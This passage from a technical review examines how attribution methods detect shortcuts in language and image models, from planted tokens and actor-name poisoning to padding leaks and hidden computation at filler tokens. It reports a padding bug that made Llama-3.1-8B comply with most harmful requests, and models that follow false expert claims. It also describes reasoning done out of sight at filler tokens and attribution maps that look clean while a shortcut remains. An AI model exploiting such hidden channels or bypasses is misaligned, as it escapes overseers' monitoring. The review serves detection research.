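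Each attribution method then ranked the tokens in a text, starting with the one that pushed hardest towards the model's prediction. If the shortcut consists of k tokens,

precision = (number of planted tokens among the top k) / k,

averaged over all texts. For a single token, this is simply how often the planted token came first. For a pair, a precision of 50% can mean that the method found one of the two tokens every time. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the three datasets.

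| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean length | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% | 50–56% |
| Gradient, average over dimensions | 41% | 38–45% | 25–59% | 20–60% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% | 35–92% |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 70–99% | 47–71% | 100% | 71–88% |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 28–79% | 14–47% | 99–100% | 67–85% |
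| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% | 66–85% |

No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it ranked the single token first in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Gradient times input was perfect for single tokens in the LSTM but poor for BERT. A method that did well on single tokens could still do poorly on pairs. In full film reviews, the precision of gradient times input for the LSTM fell from 100% for a single token to 35% for a token in context.

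### Settings that change the result

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how the method turns the hundreds of numbers for each token into one score. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, as in the earlier example of the padding token with scores of 4 and −4.

Averaging can also give a token the wrong sign. With BERT on full film reviews, it ranked the planted token first in 41% of texts, yet the token's average rank across all texts was 132. Its average rank in the other 59% must have been about (132 − 0.41)/0.59 = 223, towards the bottom of a typical review, so the token evidently often had a large negative score. An auditor who ranked tokens by absolute value might have found it. Bastings and colleagues think averaging also explains why another research group found planted tokens only 12–13% of the time.

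For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline mattered most. In full film reviews, the method ranked the single token first 99% of the time with a baseline of mask tokens and 28% with padding. On the Wikipedia comments, computing attributions for the probability instead of the logit lowered precision with the mask baseline from 70% to 28%. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly changed the results.

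With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector before using it. Moving from zero towards the real vector mostly changes its length, which the rescaling then removes, so the extra steps in integrated gradients add little information.

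LIME's precision depended on how many altered texts it learned from and which token replaced the hidden words. For the single-token shortcut in BERT on the Wikipedia comments, precision was 67% with 100 altered texts and 98% with 1,000. For the token-in-context shortcut in the film-review sentences, it was 88% with the unknown-word token as the replacement and 62% with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token, which is the problem Hase and colleagues described.

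These detection results are for individual texts and come from one trained model per setting. The experiment didn't measure how often the same methods highlight "#0" in a model that doesn't rely on it, so it provides no false-alarm rate. An auditor also has to recognise the token as suspicious, which is easy for "#0" and much harder for a word that belongs in the text.

### Actor names in film reviews

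In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue, actors' names. They replaced names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

Putting these names in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the model. Its accuracy on positive test reviews was 84.1% with the original names and 54.3% with the actor from the negative reviews. On negative test reviews, the actor from the positive reviews lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified almost every review with the wrong actor. When they appeared in only 0.1%, an actor who was in the expected class 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

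To find out how the model used the names, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced some of its internal activations with those from a copy of the review containing a neutral name. The first layer after the embeddings appeared to retrieve information about the actor. A few attention heads in the last layers then turned it into evidence for a label. Copying only this pathway's activations from a review with the misleading name into one with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. Switching off the heads that focused on names reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 percentage points to 6.

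Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), uses such heads. It first selects the heads whose output noticeably changes the difference between the two labels' logits. For each token i it then adds up, over the selected heads,

HTA(i) = Σ Aᵢ × LD(xᵢW),

where Aᵢ is the attention that the last token pays to token i, xᵢ is token i's vector at that layer, and W is the matrix that turns it into what the head copies. LD measures how far the copied vector raises one label's logit above the other's. Suppose a head gives a name 50% of its attention, and the vector for the name has an LD of 4. The name scores 2. A sink with 40% of the attention and an LD of 0.1 scores only 0.04.

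To compare methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and put either the misleading actor or a random name in each. They measured how well the name's absolute score separated the two versions. HTA and LIME had similar AUCs, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA also left a wider gap between the average scores, relative to the spread of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold in advance. Eshuijs and colleagues published these figures only in charts and didn't set a threshold, so the study gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

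The comparison probably favours HTA because HTA's designers developed it by studying the same kind of shortcut in the same model. However, HTA needs much less compute than LIME, since it runs the model once per review instead of a thousand times or more. In reviews without planted names, it also highlighted the "10" in the rating "4/10", a known natural shortcut that the other two methods scored low.

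HTA can wrongly flag punctuation as a shortcut. If a model bases its conclusion on the content of a review but stores that conclusion at the final full stop, HTA may attribute most of the prediction to the full stop. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. This is another case of the stored-summary problem, and the same test applies.

### Automatic searches for shortcut tokens

The researchers in these experiments knew which token to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. A word such as "Spielberg" looks harmless in any one review, so automatic searches combine attribution with statistics from many texts.

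Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, searched for shortcuts in BERT models in three steps:

1. Average each word's attention over a whole dataset, weighted by the model's confidence, and list the words with the highest scores.
2. Compare the list with one from another dataset for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films.
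3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms, and keep the words for which this changes the model's accuracy most.

The third step is needed because a word can be specific to one kind of review and still be good evidence, as "delicious" is in restaurant reviews. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive. Three crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. This table gives the percentage of the 50 words they accepted as shortcuts.

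| Words listed after | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| Comparison with another dataset | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| Synonym test | 32% | 56% | 100% |

Attention alone mostly found legitimate sentiment words, except in the kitchen reviews. Using integrated gradients in the first step gave similar final results, with 34% for film-review sentences and 60% for Yelp.

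The percentages probably overstate how many of the words are real shortcuts. The crowd workers could tell that "utensils" doesn't express an opinion, but not whether the model relied on it. The synonym test involves the model, but a phrase such as "keep loaf fresh" could change the output just because it is unusual. When Wang and colleagues hid the accepted words during training, accuracy on other kinds of reviews rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is a small gain if the words were important shortcuts.

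In one task, the shortcut was known. A model had to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, and the training data strongly linked occupation with gender. Of 12 gendered words such as "she" and "mr", the search put six in its top 10 and nine in its top 50, so an auditor who examined 50 words would find 75% of the known cues. This test doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because the other 41 words may have included further shortcuts.

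Wang and colleagues discard words that are useful in every dataset. But such words can also mislead a model, as "good" does if the model ignores the "not" in "not good". Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, therefore keep such words in their search. They hide the words of a text one by one, starting with those that integrated gradients scores lowest, until the model changes its answer. The words still visible just before the change form a pattern, such as "never" → "contradiction".

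They count a pattern as a shortcut if it meets three conditions. The model must usually give the same answer when the pattern appears in data from another source. Its answers must be mostly right when the pattern appears in data like its training data. And in the data from the other source, it must do worse on texts that contain the pattern than on texts overall.

For example, a model for natural language inference predicted "contradiction" for 80.3% of the texts from the other source that had "never" in the second sentence. On familiar data, 99.3% of such predictions were right. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 9.0 points lower on the unfamiliar texts with "never" than on that source overall, and 55.6 points lower on those with "not".

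The search also found less obvious patterns, such as "soon" → "neutral". Several included the separator token between the two sentences, which may have helped the model detect that a word was in the second sentence.

A pattern can meet all three conditions without being a shortcut. The unfamiliar data came from a benchmark designed to be hard for models, and its sentences with "not" may be difficult for reasons unrelated to that word. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate the patterns they found, so nobody knows how many are real shortcuts.

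Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, treat the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores as shortcuts, without first separating out genuine evidence, and train a model to rely on them less. They concede that this can hide genuine evidence, such as "excellent" in a film review, so they hide words less often in texts that show fewer signs of a shortcut.

### Shortcuts without an uninformative token

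The words that these searches found are mostly negations, opinions, names and products. An auditor who measured the share of attribution on padding, separators and punctuation would miss nearly all of them. An attribution map that highlights "not" in a contradiction looks sensible, because a careful reader would also pay attention to that word. The model errs by giving "not" the same meaning in every sentence, which a score for each word can't show.

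Reliance on names is somewhat easier to spot, since a reader may find it odd that an actor's name affects whether a model classifies a review as positive. But names are a normal part of reviews, so a check for uninformative tokens would miss this unless the auditor had included names in the list of tokens to check.

Other shortcuts don't lie in any particular word. In natural language inference, models tend to answer that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. Consider "Doctors saw lawyers yesterday" and "Lawyers saw doctors yesterday". Suppose a model only computes the fraction of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first,

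f = (1/4) × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄),

where aⱼ is 1 if the first sentence contains word j and 0 otherwise, and bⱼ is the same for the second sentence. All four words match, so f = 1. With a baseline of no words, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide each matching pair's contribution equally. Each of the eight words gets 12.5% of the attribution, and the separator gets nothing. The map looks as if the model had read both sentences carefully, although it ignored who saw whom.

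This shortcut can greatly reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues report that BERT correctly judged whether two questions had the same meaning in 91.0% of ordinary pairs, but in only 33.5% of pairs from a test set designed to exploit word overlap. Their training method, which hides individual high-scoring words, raised accuracy on that test set to 41.8%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

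Bastings and colleagues left word overlap and grammatical patterns out of their experiment because they doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. A better test is to change one sentence's meaning while keeping its words, for example by swapping "doctors" and "lawyers". If the model's answer stays the same, the model may be relying on word overlap.

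### Large generative models and formatting cues

Work from 2026 has applied attribution to larger models that generate text, but with different aims. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, studied five models with eight billion parameters each. They gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a fictional expert's claim that a wrong answer was correct. Using integrated gradients, they measured how much of the support for the model's answer came from the text about the expert:

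authority share = (positive attribution on the expert's text) / (positive attribution on the expert's text and the question).

In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the average share was higher when the model followed the false claim than when it answered correctly. The difference was statistically significant in 24 combinations. In the best layout for each model, the two averages were 0.40 to 1.74 standard deviations apart. If the shares in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, these gaps would correspond to AUCs of 0.61 to 0.89. A higher average therefore doesn't show that the share can reliably warn about a single response.

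The definition of the share may also explain part of the difference. When the model answers with the letter named in the claim, the claim naturally supports that answer. When the model answers with a different letter, the claim is more likely to count against the answer, but the formula leaves out negative attribution.

The prompts in this experiment began with neutral framing that had nothing to do with the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token still had the highest score in 37.4% of responses, compared with 0.1% in the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An auditor who treated a meaningless top token as a sign of a shortcut would raise many false alarms about the newer model and almost none about the older one. In one response from another model, nine of the ten highest-scoring tokens belonged to the framing, although the model had followed the experts' false claim. Attention sinks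 are a likely cause of these high scores.

For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues exclude the framing from their formula. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, similarly leave out special tokens when they scale their maps. Leaving them out makes the maps easier to read but removes the evidence that someone auditing uninformative tokens would look for.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues examined mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks for following instructions, acting as an agent, mathematics and programming. Only about 200 of the 926 failures were clear enough to analyze. For these, they computed which input tokens made the model prefer the wrong next token to a correct one. Outside mathematics, the results suggested an explanation for most of the analyzed failures, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Too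 much weight on an irrelevant word was also common, especially in programming and agent tasks. Many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how often correct answers produce the same patterns.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, report that safety training can make a model's refusals depend on particular keywords and on the formatting around a request. They compute attribution only for the words of the request, so their scores can't be used to estimate how often attribution would reveal the formatting cue.

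None of these 2026 studies gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for shortcuts, and no published rates are known for formatting cues. Rates are also missing for spurious tokens in LoRA fine-tuning and for judges misled by empty answers, both of which researchers studied by changing inputs.

In the following table, the detection rate for single texts is how often the planted token ranked first. "Not measured" means the same as in the table for image models.

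| Study | Cue | Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | Single planted token, BERT | Gradient length | 99% of texts | Not measured |
| Bastings and colleagues | Single planted token, BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 70–99% of texts | Not measured |
| Bastings and colleagues | Single planted token, LSTM | Gradient length | 37–100% of texts | Not measured |
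| Bastings and colleagues | Two planted tokens | Six methods | Not measured (precision 14–100%) | Not measured |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Actor's name | HTA, LIME and integrated gradients | Not measured (HTA and LIME had higher AUCs than integrated gradients) | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Gendered words | Attention and corpus comparison | 75% of known words (9 of 12) in the top 50 | Not measured |
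| Wang and colleagues | Unknown words in reviews | Attention, corpus comparison and synonyms | Not measured | Not measured (people rejected 0–68% of the top 50 words) |
| Haraguchi and colleagues | Unknown words and phrases | Integrated gradients and data from another source | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | False claim by an expert | Integrated gradients | Not measured (higher average share in 29 of 30 set-ups) | Not measured (neutral first token ranked top in 0.1–37.4% of responses) |
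| Tan, Zhang and colleagues | None planted | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Not measured | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Formatting and keywords | Masking single words | Not measured | Not measured |

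## Looking for hidden computation in filler, punctuation and padding

Some recent language models answer more accurately when a row of dots or numbers separates the question from the answer, which suggests that they do useful computation at meaningless tokens. Attribution is a poor way to detect this computation because it can score the filler near zero even when the model depends on it. An auditor who suspects a hidden channel in such tokens should rule out two other explanations.

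| Possible hidden channel | What happens | Simplest test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking padding | A software error lets padding tokens affect the output. | Run the same text with different amounts of padding. The output shouldn't change. |
| Computation at filler tokens | The model uses the extra positions to work on the question. | Compare accuracy with and without the filler. |
| Labels in the formatting | Length, spacing or spelling gives away the right answer. | Train a simple classifier on the formatting alone. |

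Only computation at filler tokens counts as hidden computation. Padding that affects the model's output is a bug, and formatting that correlates with the label is an ordinary shortcut.

### Padding that leaks into the computation

A programmer can leave padding unmasked by forgetting to tell a popular software library which tokens to ignore. Himelstein and colleagues imitated this error in ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They put 1 to 128 padding tokens in front of each prompt and had the software treat the padding as real text.

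Padding changed the internal vectors most in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, as measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without padding, averaged over layers and prompts. In three of those four, answer quality also dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B answered sensibly with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced unrelated fragments with 16. The Gemma models were robust to padding.

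The tests of bias and safety used Llama-3.1-8B. With more padding, its answers relied less on stereotypes about age. Its use of stereotypes about physical appearance increased up to 16 padding tokens and then decreased. The model refused most harmful requests when they had fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them when they had 128.

With this bug, the answer to one user could depend on the length of other users' prompts in the same batch. The study doesn't show how often deployed systems have the bug. An auditor can check a system by adding padding and comparing the outputs, which should match apart from rounding errors. Attribution could also reveal the bug, but not if the baseline for the padding is padding itself.

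### Labels in the formatting

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) tests whether six surface features of a text are enough to predict the label in well-known benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with made-up ones, the features separated the two with an AUC of 0.973, largely because the made-up answers were much longer. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the AUC was 0.821, compared with 0.710 for word count alone. A model trained on either benchmark could therefore learn to recognise many false answers without checking any facts. On BoolQ and PIQA, the AUCs were close to chance, at 0.525 and 0.509.

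The way zeros are written in a dataset can reveal the label. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) describes an audit of a dataset for detecting network attacks. The audit checks whether "0" and "0.0" in the same column belong to different classes, and calculates each column's separation rate, the fraction of rows whose value occurs under only one label. A column of unique serial numbers would have a rate of 1 but wouldn't help a model classify new rows, so the audit also trains a decision tree on each column alone and tests it on held-out rows.

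Attribution might highlight a stray "0.0", but it is less suited to finding a length cue, which doesn't belong to any one token. Changing the formatting but not the meaning is a better test for both kinds of cue.

### Tests of filler tokens

A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how filler after a question could help a model answer it. Each filler token can attend to the question, so the model can compute something at that position. When the model produces the answer, it can attend to the filler tokens and use the results. Filler placed before the question shouldn't help in this way, because it can't attend to later tokens.

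In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) inserted filler such as "a b c d e" before the answer and found no gain for the early commercial models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler. The paper trained a small four-layer Llama model on a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short rows of digits and must decide whether any three rows add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) add up to (10, 10), which counts as zero. With 12 rows, the model was right 66% of the time without filler, which was close to guessing, and 100% of the time with dots as filler.

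The dots help because they let the model work on many pairs of rows at once. Twelve rows make 66 pairs. In one layer, each dot can hold the sum of a different pair, and in the next layer the model can check whether a third row brings any of these sums to zero.

However, the model needed special training, in which half of the examples showed the pair sums written out and the other half had dots in their place. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Training on written solutions whose steps depended on earlier steps also failed in eight of nine runs.

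More recent models can benefit without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems with no written reasoning and added filler such as "1 2 3" after the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* ran similar tests on 13 models, and *Reading Between the Dots* tested open-weight models. The table shows some of their results.

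| Study | Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Greenblatt | GPT-5.2 | Arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* | Gemini 3 Flash | Arithmetic | 51.0% | 61.7% |
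| *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* | DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* | Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| *Reading Between the Dots* | DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| *Reading Between the Dots* | Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
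| *Reading Between the Dots* | DeepSeek V3 | Adding two atomic numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% |

The effect depends on the model and the task. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when the filler was counting, but repeating the problem ten times raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%. Greenblatt suggests that filler may help only with arithmetic, since even the word problems involved some arithmetic.

The largest gain from filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 30 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those answers, which may have left mostly easier problems. GPT-5.5 was right on at least 98.5% of the problems without filler, so measuring a gain in models that strong would require harder problems.

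Filler cannot replace written reasoning. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but each one still passes through a fixed number of layers. To take more steps in sequence, the model has to write a token and read it back. The paper proves that a model with only filler can do no better than the best possible procedure with a fixed number of steps.

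They also tested this by asking models to track an object through a series of rotations among 60 orientations. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time for four rotations. When they replaced the reasoning with filler, no model they tested exceeded 3% accuracy, and guessing would give 1.7%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same replacement lowered four models' accuracy by between 52 and 60 percentage points.

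These losses don't contradict the gains in the table, because the table compares filler with no reasoning. The proof concerns problems that keep getting longer, so it doesn't rule out hidden computation on short ones.

### Content and position

Attribution to input tokens measures how much a token's content mattered, but filler may help by giving the model extra positions at which to compute. Suppose a model's log-odds for the right answer are 0.5 without filler, 1.9 with the word "pause" repeated 100 times, and 2.0 with 100 dots. An auditor computes integrated gradients for the dots, using the repeated "pause" as the baseline. By completeness, the scores add up to 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1, although the dots raised the log-odds by 1.5. The other 1.4 comes from the 100 extra positions, which the input and the baseline both have.

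Taking absolute values might increase the share if positive and negative scores had cancelled, but the share still wouldn't measure the effect of the extra positions.

Occlusion has the same limitation if the auditor replaces one filler with another. Deleting the filler measures the effects of its content and position together. *LLM-Microscope* reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered models' scores. The deletions removed places where the models could store information, but they also made the text less natural and sometimes less clear, so the lower scores alone don't show that the models were doing hidden computation.

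Attribution to vectors in a middle layer is more promising, because by that layer the vectors at the filler dots may contain intermediate results. But a high score there could also come from an attention sink or a stored summary of the text.

Filler can also have a large effect by changing how a model formats its answer. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of multiplication problems without filler but almost none with a list of animal names as filler, because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. A high attribution score on the animal names would correctly show that they affected the output, but treating it as a sign of hidden computation would be a mistake.

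### Tests that change the filler

Changing the filler can show what the model uses it for. This table gives the result to expect if the model works on the question at the filler tokens, and a result that would suggest another cause.

| Test | Expected with computation at the filler | Result that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the number of tokens | Accuracy rises gradually, up to a point. | One token does as well as many. |
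| Swap one filler for another | Accuracy hardly changes. | Accuracy depends strongly on the words. |
| Stop the filler from attending to the question | The gain disappears. | The gain remains. |
| Copy in activations from another question | The output moves towards the other question's answer. | The output hardly changes. |

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 46.8% without filler to 56.5% with counting to 30 and 58.7% with counting to 100, then fell to 55.5% with counting to 1,000. When Pfau and colleagues gave their trained model 60% of the original filler dots and retrained only its last attention layer, it reached 98% accuracy. On an easier version of the problem that doesn't require filler, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy.

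A single token can also matter as a cue. In an experiment from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3-235B answered two questions in a row. Deleting its reasoning about the first lowered its accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing that reasoning with one random token fully restored the accuracy, which evidently depended on having something in that place rather than on the reasoning itself.

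The content of the filler seems to matter little for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 51% on competition problems with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum, a nonsense Latin placeholder text. But DeepSeek V3's accuracy on simple sums was about ten percentage points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones.

Qwen3-235B was even more sensitive. In one set of multiplication tests, 13 of 17 kinds of filler lowered its accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt contained ten. The content can therefore affect how well a model uses the extra positions, so a strong effect of the filler's identity doesn't rule out hidden computation.

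Filler placed after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for filler placed before it. This fits the idea that the model works on the question at the filler tokens, which can access the question only if they come after it. The gain was just as large when the prompt didn't mention the filler, so the model wasn't simply following an instruction to use it.

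But filler can also help without access to the question. On multiplication without worked examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler must have helped in some way other than by processing the question, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

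Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose such a mechanism. They put long rows of symbols such as slashes before the question, where no work on the question is possible. Six models improved by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on MATH-500. The symbols take some attention away from the real words and add nearly the same vector to each word's representation,

new attention output = λ × old attention output + constant,

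where λ is slightly below 1. In the first layer, this leaves fewer neurons with activations near zero. Shi and colleagues obtained similar gains by moving such activations away from zero directly, with no added tokens. That supports their explanation for small gains like these, but doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 benefits so much more from filler after the question.

The strongest evidence of computation at filler tokens comes from copying activations between questions. *Reading Between the Dots* paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with questions that added the same number to a different fact. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on both, then took the information that later tokens can read from the dots in one run and copied it into the other. On average, the answer to the question it came from rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the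 next token. The model gave that answer 13% of the time.

An ordinary attention sink couldn't produce this result, because its vector is nearly the same for every question. For systems of equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of the answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. Most of the changes therefore damaged the calculation without transferring the donor's result.

The researchers also located some of the information by transplanting only the 12 filler positions where the first number in a sum of two atomic numbers was easiest to decode. This moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 when they transplanted all the filler and 12 when they transplanted only the other 41 positions.

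Setting activations to zero is a simpler test but harder to interpret. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* reports that GPT-2 could answer questions when only the question mark's vector remained in layer 4. But it did badly when the researchers zeroed only the full stops. Keeping more tokens, including the question mark, made the result worse, so accuracy after zeroing isn't a direct measure of how much information remains.

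In a DeepSeek model, replacing the first full stop's vector at layer 4 with one from another text led the answers to match that other text about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for the surrounding layers. The same swap had little effect on Gemma's answers.

### Whether the error rates are known

No one seems to have published false-alarm or detection rates for attribution as a sign of hidden computation. The nearest figures come from *Reading Between the Dots*, which tries to read intermediate results from the vectors at the filler tokens. It converts each vector into the words and numbers the model would produce from it, then gives a list of the strongest candidates to another language model, the judge, which guesses what the calculation involved. The better of two judges found the intermediate results in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and the model, but was right only about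 1% of the time when the lists were shuffled.

These figures aren't detection rates for hidden computation, because the researchers chose tasks with easily named intermediate results and scored only questions that the model answered correctly. They also didn't count how often the method would report hidden computation where there was none. Reading a result from the filler doesn't prove that the model used it, so the transplants are important.

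To measure error rates, researchers could compare prompts where filler is known to help with prompts where it isn't. Qwen3-235B would be a suitable model, because counting as filler helped it count the variables in computer code but not multiply when the prompt contained ten worked examples. They could set a threshold for the filler's share of attribution and count how many groups of prompts of each kind exceeded it.

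Labelling individual prompts by whether the model used the filler would be harder. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, filler changed about 9% of its answers from wrong to right but raised overall accuracy by only about three percentage points, so it must also have changed about 6% from right to wrong. A single corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that the model did useful computation at the filler tokens.

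## Maps that look right while the shortcut remains

Developers can train a model so that its attribution falls on chosen regions, such as the lungs rather than a hospital marker. This sometimes removes the shortcut, but it can also improve the map much more than it reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut. People can also deliberately falsify maps. A low attribution share on uninformative inputs is therefore only weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts if its developers tried to lower that share.

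### Penalising attribution during training

Explanation-guided training adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The term grows when attribution falls outside a region that people have approved. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a version based on gradients:

loss = prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + weight penalty.

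Here Aₙ_d is 1 if input d of example n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The weight penalty is a standard term that discourages large weights. Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients for irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them for relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

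They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

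### How a model can satisfy the penalty

Because gradients reflect only small changes to an input, a model can have a gradient of zero at every training image and still depend on the cue. Suppose s is 0 when an image has no hospital tag and 1 when it has one, and the tag affects the output through

f = 3s² − 2s³.

Adding the tag raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope, 6s − 6s², is zero at s = 0 and s = 1. If every training image has either a complete tag or none, the penalty is zero and the gradient map shows nothing on the tag. Occlusion would still give the tag a score of 1, and so would integrated gradients with an untagged baseline.

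Heo, Piratla and colleagues found this problem in a small trained network (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023). The penalty had made the network insensitive to the irrelevant input near each training point, but its decisions still depended on that input overall. A much stronger weight penalty fixed this by making the whole function smoother, but smoothing also limits what a model can learn from genuine evidence.

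Heo and colleagues instead change the irrelevant region during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer. They tested this on digits placed beside a panel whose colour revealed the label. Accuracy on the worst digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty and 51.4% with the most damaging changes a search could find. Combining the penalty with these changes raised it to 95.8%. They suggest that the penalty alone had also weakened the model's response to the digits, while the changes alone had not fully suppressed its response to the panel.

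### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

The most direct comparison of what guidance does to the map and to the model comes from Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the ten kinds of clothing. They planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the top left corner
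- a type of background, such as pictures of ships
- a colour cast over the whole image

The cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One set of test images had the same correlation, while in another the cue was random and matched only 10% of the time. The researchers trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using four kinds of guidance:

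| Guidance | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The prediction error on a copy that shows only the object |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers when the object is covered |
| Invariance | The share of attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the object's outline |

The first two change the model's input images, while the last two act on the gradient map. Invariance also makes the attribution share itself a training target.

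The attribution penalties raised the object's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on object-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. Accuracy gains were largest where the shortcut was strong and easy to separate from the object. Without a planted shortcut, no kind of guidance helped noticeably.

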